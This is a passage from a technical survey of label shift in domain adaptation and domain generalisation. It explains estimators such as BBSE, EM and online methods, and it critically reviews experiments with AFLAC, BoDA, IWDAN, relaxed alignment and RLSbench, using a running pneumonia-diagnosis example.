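Factorizable joint shift, the subject of Tasche's paper, shows how much can remain undetermined. It assumes that

Q(x, y) = h(x) g(y) P(x, y)

for some functions h and g. Label shift is the case where h is constant, covariate shift the case where g is constant, and any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche notes that test inputs alone do not determine the shift. In the running example they leave the proportion completely open. If g(1)/g(0) is 1/9, then the share of positives is 10%, as under label shift. If it is 1, the share is 36%, as under covariate shift. If it is 9, the share is 77%. For every share strictly between 0% and 100%, some pair of functions fits the observed 26% of cases with the sign.

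Tasche therefore adds the constraint that g(y) equals the label weight, so h must average 1 within each training class. With the binary sign, this forces h to be 1, leaving only label shift. With richer inputs, P(X|Y) can change in ways that satisfy the constraint, and the true weights still satisfy the condition under which EM stops. BBSE can give wrong weights here because the confusion matrix can change. However, checking the constraint requires test labels.

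Under generalised label shift, the estimators work if the classifier uses only the representation Z, whose distribution given the label is the same in the training and test domains. A classifier that also uses other parts of the input may have a different confusion matrix in the test domain. Algorithms that combine these estimators with feature alignment have to find Z and the label weights together because each depends on the other.

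### Proportions that keep changing

The methods so far treat the test domain as one fixed distribution, but in a clinic, the share of patients with pneumonia can change every week. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* studies this setting, where cases arrive one after another and the model must adapt without ever receiving their true labels.

The key step is to obtain an unbiased estimate of a classifier's current loss. Let q_t(y) be the class proportions at time t, and let L_y be the classifier's average loss on class y, which labelled training data provide. Under label shift, the expected loss at time t is Σ q_t(y) L_y. Applying the inverse confusion matrix to a single prediction gives an estimate of q_t. In the running example, the estimated share of positives is 4/3 after a case with the sign and −1/3 after a case without it, the same values as b above. Neither is a possible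 proportion, but over many cases they average to the correct share. The rule "always negative" errs on every positive case and on no negative case, so its estimated error is also 4/3 or −1/3, which averages to 10% when 10% of cases are positive.

With such estimates, ordinary online learning methods apply. Online gradient descent changes the classifier slightly after each case, in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. Its guarantee concerns regret, which is the total loss over T cases minus that of the best fixed classifier chosen with hindsight. For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the expected regret is at most

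D · G · √T,

where D is the largest distance between two sets of allowed parameters and G limits the typical size of the estimated gradients. The average regret per case then shrinks as 1/√T. A poor base classifier makes G larger. For the one that predicts "positive" for 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the single-case estimates are 5.5 and −4.5.

The best fixed classifier can be an undemanding standard. If the share of positives alternates between long periods at 10% and at 90%, following the sign errs 20% of the time throughout, while switching between "always negative" and "always positive" errs only 10% of the time. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best classifier at each moment. Let V be the sum of all changes in the proportions over the T cases. If the learner averages the last M single-case estimates, then random error adds up to about T/√M and outdated data to about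 M·V. The best window has a length of about (T/V)^(2/3), and the total error is then of order

T^(2/3) · V^(1/3).

Bai et al. (2022) and Baby et al. (2023) proved dynamic regret guarantees of this order for algorithms that do not need V as an input. Such a guarantee is useful if V grows more slowly than T, because the average error then goes to zero.

Suppose the share of positives falls steadily from 50% to 10% over 10,000 cases. An average of the last 100 single-case estimates has a standard error of about 8 percentage points and lags behind the true share by 0.2 points. Averaging the last 1,000 gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a lag of 2 points. Averaging the last 5,000 reduces the standard error to 1.1 points but increases the lag to 10 points.

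*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang et al., 2025) studies how to estimate the latest value of a drifting quantity when the speed of the drift is unknown. Its method applies a wavelet transform, which describes a sequence by its changes over short and long periods, and removes the changes that are small enough to be noise. The paper proves that the error is at most a logarithmic factor times the error of a well-chosen window. For 10,000 observations and a 5% chance of failure, that factor is about 185, so if a good window estimates a proportion to within 3 percentage points, the bound exceeds 100 points and is uninformative. As with the bound for BBSE, the rate is more informative than the constant. The proof also assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every step, which is only approximately true of single-case estimates because their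 variance depends on the current proportion.

### Why domain generalisation cannot use these estimators

Every estimator in this section needs inputs from the test domain. BBSE uses them to estimate μ, EM averages over them, and the online methods receive them one at a time. Domain generalisation provides no test inputs, so C is known but μ is not, and the training data are consistent with any test label proportions.

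For domains ordered in time, one way to make up for the missing data is to assume that change is gradual. *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present* (Fakoor, Mueller et al., 2022) presents a method that predicts one step ahead with no data from the next period, by training on past data weighted by its similarity to the present. If the loss never exceeds 1, it increases over one step by at most twice the total variation distance between the two periods. Under strict label shift with two classes, that distance is the change in the share of positives, so a change of one percentage point can add at most 0.02 to the loss. The assumption of gradual change fails if prevalence jumps, as in an outbreak.

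Another option is to assume that the test domain resembles the training domains. Under strict label shift, a fixed classifier's error rate on each class is the same in every domain, so its expected overall error rate depends only on the expected class proportions. If the new domain is equally likely to have 10% or 50% positives, the best fixed rule is the one for 30%, which is to follow the sign. ERM on an equal pool of the two domains chooses the same rule.

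A learner with no basis for expecting particular label proportions can follow the sign, because no other rule based on the sign has a lower maximum error. But if 10% of cases are positive, following the sign gives an error of 20% when 10% is achievable.

Estimating the share of positives from a small batch of test inputs could avoid much of that loss. If the true share is 10%, the BBSE estimate from 100 unlabelled cases has a standard error of 7 percentage points. In about nine batches out of ten, the estimate falls below 20%, the threshold for switching to "always negative".

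## Experiments with imposed label shift and no test data

If researchers change only the label proportions of the training domains, they can attribute a change in accuracy to label shift. Such experiments do not show how often shifts of that size occur in practice. With one possible exception, the methods in this section receive no data from the test domain, so they cannot estimate its label proportions. Any gain must come from better features or from an assumption about the proportions that happens to suit the test data.

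### How AFLAC changes the adversarial penalty

Akuzawa and colleagues call their method AFLAC (adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint). It aims for H(D|Y), the harmless maximum of H(D|Z) when there is no label noise. Like DANN, it trains a domain classifier on Z. In alternation with this, the features and the label classifier minimise

label loss + γ · KL(P(D|Y) ‖ q(D|Z)),

where q(D|Z) stands for the domain classifier's probabilities and γ for the strength of the penalty. The target P(D|Y=y) is the share of class y that comes from each domain, which anyone can count in the training data.

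In an equal pool of the 50% and 10% domains from the running example, 83% of the positives come from the 50% domain, but only 36% of the negatives do. AFLAC pushes the domain classifier's probability for the 50% domain towards 0.83 on positives and 0.36 on negatives, while DANN pushes it towards 0.5 on both. AFLAC's penalty is therefore zero for a feature that equals the label, 0.10 bits for the radiologist's sign and 0.15 bits for a constant feature. DANN's penalty is instead lowest for the constant feature and highest for the one that equals the label.

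### Rotated digits with uneven class proportions

Akuzawa and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees and treated each angle as a domain. Every domain had 100 images of each digit from 5 to 9, but the number for each digit from 0 to 4 varied between domains. They tested on each angle in turn after training on the other five.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The link is I(D;Y) in bits, calculated from the sample sizes with the 0° domain held out. CIDDG is a class-conditional version of DANN. The control is AFLAC with P(D) as its target instead of P(D|Y), so it aims for full invariance, as DANN does.

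| Images of each digit 0–4, from 0° to 75° | Link | ERM | DANN | CIDDG | Control | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 0.007 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| 100, 85, 70, 55, 40, 25 | 0.026 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| 100, 25, 100, 25, 100, 25 | 0.073 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

AFLAC's lead over the control grows as the link strengthens, from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3 points. Since the two methods differ only in the target of the penalty, this is good evidence that full invariance hurts performance when there is label shift among the training domains. With the 0° domain as the test domain and the strongest link, AFLAC improved on the control only for the digits whose counts varied. Their average F-measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 76.6 with the control and 80.0 with AFLAC, while that of the other digits was about 83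 with both.

The comparison with ERM is less favourable to the theory. DANN beat ERM in all three variants, and by the most where the link was strongest. AFLAC's lead over DANN shrank from 1.8 to 1.2 points as the link grew. DANN probably never came close to matching the features. In the last variant, digits 0 to 4 make up 50% of some domains and 20% of others, so exact matching would force an average error of at least 15% on a pair of such training domains, whereas DANN's average error on unseen angles was 8.3%.

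The way Akuzawa and colleagues chose γ probably protected DANN from a harmful penalty. They tried values from 0.0001 to 10 and kept the one that worked best on validation images from the training domains, where such a penalty would have worsened the results. In further tests on several data sets, the gap between AFLAC and the control widened under strong penalties. DANN and the control sometimes beat AFLAC at a well-chosen γ, but choosing γ on the validation data did not reliably find that value.

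None of the variants has equal class proportions in every domain, so the experiments do not show how AFLAC compares with the control when there is no label shift. The experiments also do not include class-balanced ERM. Weighting the images so that each class has the same share in every domain would remove the link between domain and class, and therefore the conflict in DANN's objective. Akuzawa and colleagues mention that earlier researchers proposed such weights, but did not test whether DANN with these weights would do as well as AFLAC.

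### Data sets with naturally uneven proportions

Akuzawa and colleagues then used three data sets without changing their label proportions. These tests show how the methods perform under realistic label shift, but they cannot isolate its effect, because the domains also differ in other ways.

The WISDM wearable-sensor data cover 36 people and six activities. The researchers cut the recordings into 18,210 three-second windows and held out 16 people for testing. The link among the training users was 0.181 bits, the strongest in the study, yet the methods hardly differed. ERM reached 84.0%, DANN 83.8%, the control 83.7%, and both CIDDG and AFLAC 84.4%, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

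PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. People make up 26% of the photographs but only 4% of the sketches. AFLAC's average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 67.4% for ERM and 67.2% for both DANN and the control. AFLAC did better than ERM on photographs and art, matched it on cartoons, and did worse on sketches (60.1% against 61.4%). ERM led DANN and the control by at most 0.3 points on WISDM and PACS, yet Akuzawa and colleagues take this as evidence that the link between domain and class harms invariance methods.

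IEMOCAP contains emotional speech by ten actors. AFLAC averaged 64.0%, the control 63.3%, ERM 62.4% and DANN 60.3%. Akuzawa and colleagues point out that AFLAC tended to beat the control where the link between speaker and emotion was strongest, as their theory predicts. It led by 0.3 to 1.5 points on those four actors. DANN's deficit against ERM comes from one actor outside those four, on whose speech DANN reached 47.2% and ERM 76.6%. On the other nine actors, DANN averaged 61.7% and ERM 60.9%. The link was only moderate for the actor on whom DANN failed, at 0.045 bits, so something other than label shift may have caused the failure.

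### A variational model for both kinds of shift

Liu and colleagues try to make P(Z|Y) equal across domains and to correct for label proportions in the same model, which they call VBCLS. One network guesses the label of an image. An encoder takes the image and this guess and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, from which the model draws Z. Two losses then shape the encoder:

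1. A penalty pulls the Gaussians from every domain towards a single standard Gaussian.
2. A separate decoder for each domain tries to reconstruct the image from Z and the label, so that Z has to retain information about the image.

The final classifier receives Z and the guessed label. For an image from training domain i, the model multiplies the classifier's probability for class y by P_i(y)/P̄(y), where P̄ is the class distribution of the pooled training data. This is the label-weight correction, with each training domain treated as the test domain.

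The standard Gaussian is the same for every class and domain. If each image's Gaussian matched it exactly, Z would contain no information about the label, and the classifier would have to rely on the guess. The method therefore depends on the decoders to prevent an exact match.

On VLCS, which has photographs of five kinds of object from four collections, VBCLS averaged 76.9% accuracy on unseen collections. The best competitor reached 75.4% and CIDDG 69.6%. On PACS, the figures were 77.6%, 76.1% and 68.9%. Without the correction for label proportions, VBCLS fell to 73.7% on VLCS and 74.6% on PACS, below the best competitor on both. The correction added about three points, twice the method's lead over that competitor. The comparisons include neither ERM nor a class-balanced model, so it is unclear how much the variational part contributes.

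Those tests use the natural label proportions. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on two of the VLCS collections, resampled so that their label proportions differed by various amounts. They conclude that VBCLS is robust to label shift, but they also report that it estimates the test domain's label distribution without retraining the network. Such an estimate requires test inputs, so VBCLS may have had information that domain generalisation does not allow.

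### Several domains with long-tailed classes

A data set is long-tailed if a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, study training domains that each have their own long tail, so a class can be common in one domain and rare in another.

Yang and colleagues first separated the effect of uneven classes from the effect of label shift. They trained a network with ERM on two digit datasets, MNIST-M and SVHN, and used the same balanced test sets in every condition. With balanced classes in both domains, the network reached 90.5% accuracy. When both domains had the same long tail, it still gave a digit similar features in the two domains. When the tails differed, the features of the two domains separated and accuracy was the lowest of the three conditions. Yang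 and colleagues explain that a network can lower its training loss by distinguishing the domains, because the domain then helps predict the digit. Label shift among the training domains can therefore damage features even without an invariance penalty. The test images came from the same two domains, so the experiment does not show how the damage affects performance on an unseen domain.

Their method, BoDA, adds a loss that pulls the features of each image towards the average features of its class in the other domains and away from the averages of other classes. The aim is label-conditional invariance. To keep large groups from dominating, BoDA divides each distance by the number of training images that share the image's class and domain. It also gives more weight to averages over many images, because averages over a few are unreliable. On the digits with different tails, BoDA was 9.5 points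 more accurate than ERM.

Yang and colleagues then built long-tailed versions of five image benchmarks, again with balanced test sets from the training domains. This time the baselines included simple class-balancing methods. One of these, CRT, keeps the features that ERM learned and retrains only the final classifier, drawing every class equally often. Averaged over the five benchmarks, ERM reached 77.6%, CRT 79.2% and the best version of BoDA, which includes the same retraining step, 80.5%. Balancing the classifier thus achieved more than half of BoDA's gain over ERM. On TerraIncognita, a set of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations, it achieved 6.3 of BoDA's 7.7 points.

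These tests favour balancing because the test classes are equally common by design, so a classifier trained on balanced classes has the right threshold. At a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, balancing could make the threshold worse.

Yang and colleagues also tested BoDA on unseen domains, using the standard benchmarks with their natural proportions. ERM averaged 63.3%, CORAL 64.5%, BoDA 65.5% and a combination of BoDA and CORAL 66.2%. BoDA's largest gain over ERM was 4.1 points on TerraIncognita, where the label imbalance across domains is most severe. This pattern fits the idea that label shift harms ERM, but five data sets that differ in many ways are weak evidence for it. BoDA again retrained its classifier on balanced classes, and the comparison includes no ERM model retrained the same way, so some of the gain may come from balancing alone.

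### A bound that separates the two shifts, and RC-ALIGN

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* builds on BoDA's alignment loss. It begins with a bound on the loss in a held-out domain i. Let π_i(c) be the proportion of class c in that domain, π(c) its proportion in the pool of the other domains, and R_c the average loss on class c in the pool. Then

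loss in domain i ≤ loss in the pool + Σ |π_i(c) − π(c)| · R_c + L · Σ π_i(c) · W_c,

where both sums run over the classes. The first sum measures prior shift and the second feature shift. W_c is the Wasserstein distance between the features of class c in domain i and in the pool, which is the smallest average distance over which one distribution has to move to become the other. L limits how fast the loss can change with the features.

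The proof introduces an imaginary domain with the class proportions of domain i and the features of the pool. The first sum comes from comparing this domain with the pool, which differs from it only in class proportions, and the second comes from comparing it with domain i, which differs from it only in features.

With 50% positives in the pool, 10% in the held-out domain and the same P(Z|Y) in both, the feature term is zero. The rule that follows the radiologist's sign errs on 20% of each class, so the bound is 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.36, while the true error is 0.20. The bound is higher because it adds the absolute values of two changes that cancel.

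A second theorem is meant to connect feature shift to the alignment loss. It bounds the average Wasserstein distance by the sum of the alignment loss, the spread of the features within each class, and the diameter of the feature space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter, and the other two terms are never negative. The inequality therefore holds however badly the features are aligned, and gives no reason to minimise the alignment loss. An earlier line of the proof also subtracts the logarithm of the number of class averages being compared, which can make the bound informative.

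The training method, RC-ALIGN, holds out each training domain in turn and repeats four steps.

1. Average the features of each class in each of the remaining domains.
2. Mix the features of images from two of these domains, and compute the classification loss plus the alignment loss on the mixtures.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers this combined loss, which produces a temporary model.
4. Compute the temporary model's classification loss on the held-out domain, and use its gradient to update the original model.

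The procedure favours models that predict well in a new domain after one step of aligning the other domains with each other. It does not specifically correct for prior shift. According to the paper, ordinary classification loss reduces the prior term by lowering each R_c. However, that loss gives rare classes little weight, while a class's weight in the bound grows with the change in its proportion. A class with 1% of the training images and 30% of the test images would contribute heavily to the bound but have very little influence on training.

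RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0% accuracy on unseen domains of four standard benchmarks, compared with 68.9% for ERM, 71.2% for BoDA and 72.6% for PCL, the best competitor. It had the highest accuracy on VLCS (81.0%) and TerraIncognita (52.6%), but not on PACS or Office-Home. On VLCS, adding only the alignment loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. Adding the held-out steps then raised it to 80.2%, and mixing the features raised it to 81.0%. More than half of the gain therefore came from aligning classes across domains.

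On the five long-tailed benchmarks, RC-ALIGN averaged 81.7%, 1.2 points more than the best version of BoDA and 2.5 more than CRT. It also had the highest accuracy in the worst domain on four of the five. The baseline results come from Yang and colleagues, who tested on the training domains. The paper describes its own evaluation as using held-out domains, but RC-ALIGN's 98.4% on long-tailed PACS is hard to reconcile with that, since it reached only 87.5% on unseen domains of ordinary PACS. The long-tailed results are therefore better read as a measure of accuracy on rare classes in familiar domains. The experiments do not test whether combining RC-ALIGN's features with a class-balanced classifier would add the gains of both.

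### Class balancing on unseen domains

In *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, Cao, Liu and Chen (2026) changed the class proportions of the training domains, tested on unseen domains, and included both invariance methods and class balancing among more than twenty baselines, a comparison that the other studies lack.

In a preliminary experiment on PACS, people were the most common class in one training domain and the rarest in another, with a ratio of 400 to 1 between the largest and smallest classes. This imbalance lowered the area under the ROC curve on validation images from the training domains, and aligning the domains lowered it further. The area measures how well a model ranks images of a class above other images, regardless of the decision threshold, so the drop suggests damaged features rather than a wrong threshold, as the proofs about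 matched features would predict.

On unseen domains, alignment did better than those proofs might suggest. In the mildest of the three main settings, DANN reached 76.7% on VLCS and 82.8% on PACS, compared with 74.4% and 82.2% for ERM. A class-weighted loss did no better than ERM, with 74.4% and 82.1%. Balanced Softmax, which adjusts the outputs during training so that the final model treats all classes as equally common, reached 73.0% and 83.2%. On VLCS, it raised accuracy on rare classes from 58.6% to 68.7% but lowered it on common ones from 73.6% to 69.9%. Without test data, balancing means guessing the new label proportions, and whether it raises overall accuracy depends on how common the rare classes turn out to be.

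The other two settings differ in whether the training domains have the same long tail. Cao and colleagues' method, NDCL, gives every class the same total weight in the classification loss, pushes the predictions for different classes apart, and aligns the average prediction for each class across domains. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen domains of Office-Home, with accuracy on rare classes in brackets.

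| Method | Same long tail in all training domains | Different class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1 (25.4) | 52.3 (42.9) |
| Balanced Softmax | 48.6 (33.0) | 52.8 (44.4) |
| NDCL | 49.0 (30.5) | 55.7 (47.6) |

When all the training domains had the same long-tailed class distribution, Balanced Softmax improved on ERM by 2.5 points and NDCL by 2.9. When the class proportions differed between domains, Balanced Softmax improved on ERM by only 0.5 points and NDCL by 3.4. Class balancing appears to explain most of NDCL's gain under a shared imbalance, but little of it under label shift among the training domains.

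The two settings also differ in class imbalance and domain size. With a shared tail, the most common class had about 70 times as many training images as the rarest. The ratio was only about 10 when the class proportions differed between domains, so there was less imbalance for balancing to correct. The domains were also much less equal in size in that setting, with the largest 7 to 14 times the size of the smallest. An experiment that held both ratios fixed and changed only which classes were common in each domain would measure the effect of label shift more directly.

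## Experiments with imposed label shift and unlabelled test data

Unlabelled test inputs can help a model under label shift, because a learner can use them to estimate the new label proportions. But methods such as DANN also use them to make the training and test features look alike, which is harmful when the proportions differ. Researchers have measured both effects by changing the label proportions of one domain. The results are optimistic for domain generalisation, where the learner has no test inputs and so could not use most of the corrections that worked. Much of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from networks that are small by current standards.

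### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, but USPS has more zeros and ones than other digits, and SVHN has far more ones and twos than eights and nines. The researchers converted every image to 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale so that one small network could process them all.

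They trained on four pairs of image collections, with labelled images from one collection and unlabelled images from the other, and plotted accuracy during training. Accuracy in the test domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, although accuracy on the training data kept rising. This fits their lower bound on the joint error, because the bound rises as the features of the two domains become more alike.

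To enlarge the label shift, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the test domain. Digits 0 to 4 then made up about 23% of the training images and more than half of the test images, so exact matching would force a joint error of at least 0.27. In another variant, they kept only zeros and ones in both domains and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. Accuracy again peaked and then fell, and the effect was stronger.

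Zhao and colleagues attribute the stronger effect to the larger label shift, but they also used more powerful networks in these runs. They report no run with equal label proportions, so the experiments do not show how much accuracy would have fallen without label shift. Stopping at the peak is impractical because finding it requires test labels.

### Estimating label weights while aligning features

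Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep DANN's adversarial training but change what it matches. If P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, then

Q(Z) = Σ w(y) P(Z, Y=y),

so the training features match the test features once each training example counts in proportion to the label weight of its class. In the running example, weights of 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives lower the frequency of the radiologist's sign in the training data from 50% to 26%, which is its frequency in the test domain. A domain classifier that sees the weighted data cannot use the sign to tell the domains apart, so the penalty leaves the sign alone.

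The label weights are unknown at the start. The method, IWDAN (importance-weighted domain-adversarial network), estimates them as it trains:

1. Set every label weight to 1.
2. Train for one epoch, with the current label weights in the adversarial loss. In the label loss, give every class the same total weight.
3. During the epoch, average the classifier's predicted probabilities for each training class and for the test domain. These averages supply the confusion matrix C and the prediction shares μ.
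4. Find the weights that minimise ‖μ − Cw‖², subject to w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ w(y) P(y) = 1. Move the current weights halfway towards this solution and return to step 2.

The equal class weights in step 2 come from a theorem. If P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, the joint error of any classifier on Z is at most twice its highest error rate on a single class. The rule that follows the sign reaches this limit, with a joint error of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

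The features and the label weights depend on each other, so the method could settle on wrong weights. If the network fits the training labels perfectly and matches the unweighted features exactly before the first update, it predicts each class at the same rate in both domains. Step 4 then returns weights of 1, however much the true class proportions differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not guarantee convergence to the true weights. Updating the weights after every epoch probably helps, because the features have not yet fully adapted to the old weights.

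Their first experiment used 100 tasks, each with a random subset of the classes in MNIST or USPS. IWDAN was more accurate than DANN on all 100, by 6.6% on average, and the gap grew with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions. They also used four standard image benchmarks, first unchanged and then after removing 70% of the training images from half the classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after this change. VisDA has synthetic training images and real test images, and Office-31 has images of office objects from three sources.

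| Method | MNIST and USPS | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 → 75.7 | 48.4 → 49.0 | 77.8 → 75.7 | 56.4 → 51.3 |
| DANN | 93.2 → 83.2 | 61.9 → 52.9 | 82.7 → 76.2 | 59.6 → 51.8 |
| IWDAN | 94.9 → 92.5 | 63.5 → 60.2 | 83.9 → 82.6 | 62.3 → 57.6 |
| IWDAN with the true weights | 95.3 → 94.5 | 64.2 → 62.1 | 85.3 → 84.4 | 64.7 → 60.9 |

Removing images also leaves less to learn from, but this lowered accuracy only slightly except on Office-Home, as the row without adaptation shows. DANN lost 6.6 to 9.9 points, and on Office-31 and Office-Home it lost almost all its advantage over no adaptation. IWDAN lost 1.3 to 4.7 points. The results were similar for CDAN, a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the predicted class probabilities. On the digits, CDAN's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.2%, while its weighted version fell only from 95.9%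 to 93.2%.

In an ablation on the reduced digits, using the true label weights in the adversarial loss alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while balancing the classes in the label loss alone raised it to only 84.5%. Almost all the damage therefore came from aligning features under the wrong proportions, not from the classifier's threshold. This comparison also provides some of the control that Zhao's experiments lacked. During training on the reduced digits, DANN's accuracy declined after a few epochs while IWDAN's kept rising.

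Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best test accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires test labels. They chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines later in training. The table may therefore understate the harm that unweighted alignment does in practice, and the accuracies of all the methods are probably somewhat too high.

The ablation result is encouraging for domain generalisation in one respect, because a learner that aligns several labelled training domains with one another can count the class proportions instead of estimating them.

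### Relaxed alignment

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* limits only the ratio of each feature value's frequency in the test domain to its frequency in training, which avoids estimating label weights. One version uses the domain classifier to sort each batch of training examples by how much they resemble test examples. With a limit of 5, the penalty applies only to the fifth of the batch that most resembles test examples, and the other training examples can have features that never occur in the test domain.

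The first test used synthetic data with one cluster of points per class in each domain, and each class's training and test clusters overlapped slightly. Class 1 made up half the training points and 90% of the test points, so a classifier with no training errors and exactly matched features could be right on at most 60% of test points. DANN reached 59.1%, close to this maximum, while training without adaptation reached 89.4%. All five versions of relaxed alignment reached at least 99.5% with a limit of 5.

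A perfect feature requires a limit of at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 here. With a limit of 1.5, at most 75% of test points could receive the label 1, so a classifier with no training errors would classify at most 85% of them correctly. But one version reached 99.9% accuracy, so its training cannot have enforced the limit strictly. The paper says that sorting small batches has no theoretical justification.

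The second test used MNIST and USPS. The training domain had equal numbers of all ten digits, and the test domain had either all ten or only five. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Its last row shows the sorting version with a limit of 5.

| Method | MNIST to USPS: 0–4 | 5–9 | All | USPS to MNIST: 0–4 | 5–9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 49.4 |
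| DANN | 50.0 | 28.2 | 78.5 | 57.6 | 37.1 | 81.9 |
| Relaxed alignment | 81.0 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 41.1 | 75.6 |

With all ten digits in the test domain, DANN improved on ordinary training by 11.8 and 32.5 points. With five digits missing, it did worse than ordinary training in three of four cases. The exception was USPS to MNIST with digits 5 to 9, where ordinary training did so badly that even harmful alignment improved on it.

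Relaxed alignment was better than DANN in all four cases with label shift, but it can be less accurate when the proportions are equal. Another version of it, with a limit of 5, reached only 58.5% from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, compared with DANN's 81.9%. A learner without test labels has to choose this limit, and the natural way would be to estimate the largest label weight, so relaxed alignment does not entirely remove the need to know the test proportions.

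### RLSbench

By 2023, researchers had proposed several such corrections, but had tested them on different data and often used test labels to choose settings. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) compared 13 adaptation methods under the same rules. They trained more than 30,000 models on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite photographs from different years, and hospital records from 2008 to 2013.

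The datasets provide 56 combinations of a training domain and a test domain, most of which have natural or synthetic differences in how each class looks. In some combinations, the test domain is a held-out part of the training domain, so changing its class proportions produces a strict label shift. The researchers varied only the test proportions, since a developer can often choose the training proportions. They used five levels of severity and two random draws for each, which gave 560 training and test pairs.

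They drew the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. Its parameter α was 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, with smaller values giving larger shifts, and a fifth setting left the proportions unchanged. For two classes that start out equally common, their formula gives the new share of positives a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5, where one class often nearly disappears.

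Among the methods compared, DANN and CDAN align features, as do their weighted versions, IWDAN and IWCDAN. FixMatch and Noisy Student train the network on its own predictions for the test inputs. BN-adapt only replaces the feature means and variances stored in the network's normalisation layers with those of the test data.

With little or no label shift, adaptation methods often outperformed ERM trained on labelled data from the training domain. At α = 0.5, every method except Noisy Student was less accurate than ERM on images. Methods also often did worse than ERM on tabular data under severe shift. On text, DANN and IWDAN got worse as the shift grew, while CDAN and training on the network's own predictions were less sensitive to it.

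The failure therefore extends beyond adversarial training. BN-adapt has no domain classifier, but it also assumes that a feature should have the same average in both domains. When positives become rarer, the average of any useful feature changes, and BN-adapt tries to remove this change. Methods that train on their own predictions can fail for another reason, because a classifier with the wrong threshold produces wrong labels for its own training.

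Garg and colleagues then added two existing corrections to each method:

1. Before training, sample the labelled data so that all classes are equally common. In each epoch, do the same with the test inputs, using the current predictions in place of labels.
2. After training, estimate the actual test proportions with an estimator such as RLLS, and multiply the classifier's probabilities by them.

The resampling can protect the features even when the predictions are imperfect. In the running example, suppose the classifier predicts "positive" when it finds the sign. Resampling raises the sign's frequency in the test data from 26% to 50%, which matches its frequency in training. DANN is then not pushed to suppress the sign, even though only about 17% of the resampled test cases are truly positive. The second correction sets the right threshold for the original test domain, where 10% of cases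 are positive.

Under large label shifts, the two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, but they changed it by less than 0.5 points when the label proportions stayed the same. With both corrections, the adaptation methods significantly improved on ERM even under severe shift. Resampling typically helped every method once the shift was at least moderate. Adjusting the final probabilities also helped under larger shifts, but under small ones it slightly reduced the accuracy of BN-adapt and Noisy Student. Estimated proportions always contain some error, which can outweigh a small benefit.

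No method was best everywhere. FixMatch with both corrections did best on images, and CDAN with both corrections did best on tabular data. On text, ERM with adjusted probabilities did best, without any adaptation of the features. At α = 0.5, BN-adapt with both corrections often outperformed the more elaborate methods on images.

Adaptation and estimation also helped each other. On images, and on tables under severe shift, RLLS estimated the test label proportions more accurately from the predictions of adapted networks than from those of ERM. This is expected under generalised label shift, because the training confusion matrix is a better guide to the test domain when the distribution of features given the label is more stable. On text, the estimates from ERM were slightly better.

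IWDAN and IWCDAN improved on DANN and CDAN, but under severe shift they often did worse than ERM, contrary to the good results Tachet des Combes and colleagues had reported. A probable reason is that the earlier benchmark experiments removed training images from half the classes but left the test classes fairly balanced, so IWDAN's balanced label loss produced about the right threshold. In RLSbench the test classes are uneven, and IWDAN does not adjust its final probabilities for that imbalance.

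The rule for when to stop training may also affect results. Garg and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on held-out training data. When they instead used test accuracy to decide when to stop, results differed by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, which is often more than the difference between published methods.

### Using unstable features instead of removing them

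Invariant methods discard a feature if its link with the label changes between domains. If test inputs are available, a learner can instead keep the feature and estimate the new link. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, do this for an attribute S, such as a patient's sex, that affects the input and whose association with the label Y changes. They treat each combination of Y and S as a separate class. They assume that P(X|Y,S) stays fixed while P(Y,S) changes, which is strict label shift for the combined classes.

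Suppose half the patients at a new hospital have a disease, and men make up 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. Among both men and women, the radiologist's sign is present in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. An invariant classifier uses only the sign and is wrong 20% of the time. But a man without the sign has a 69% probability of disease, and a woman with it has only a 31% probability. The best rule is therefore to predict disease for every man and no disease for every woman, which is wrong 10% of the time.

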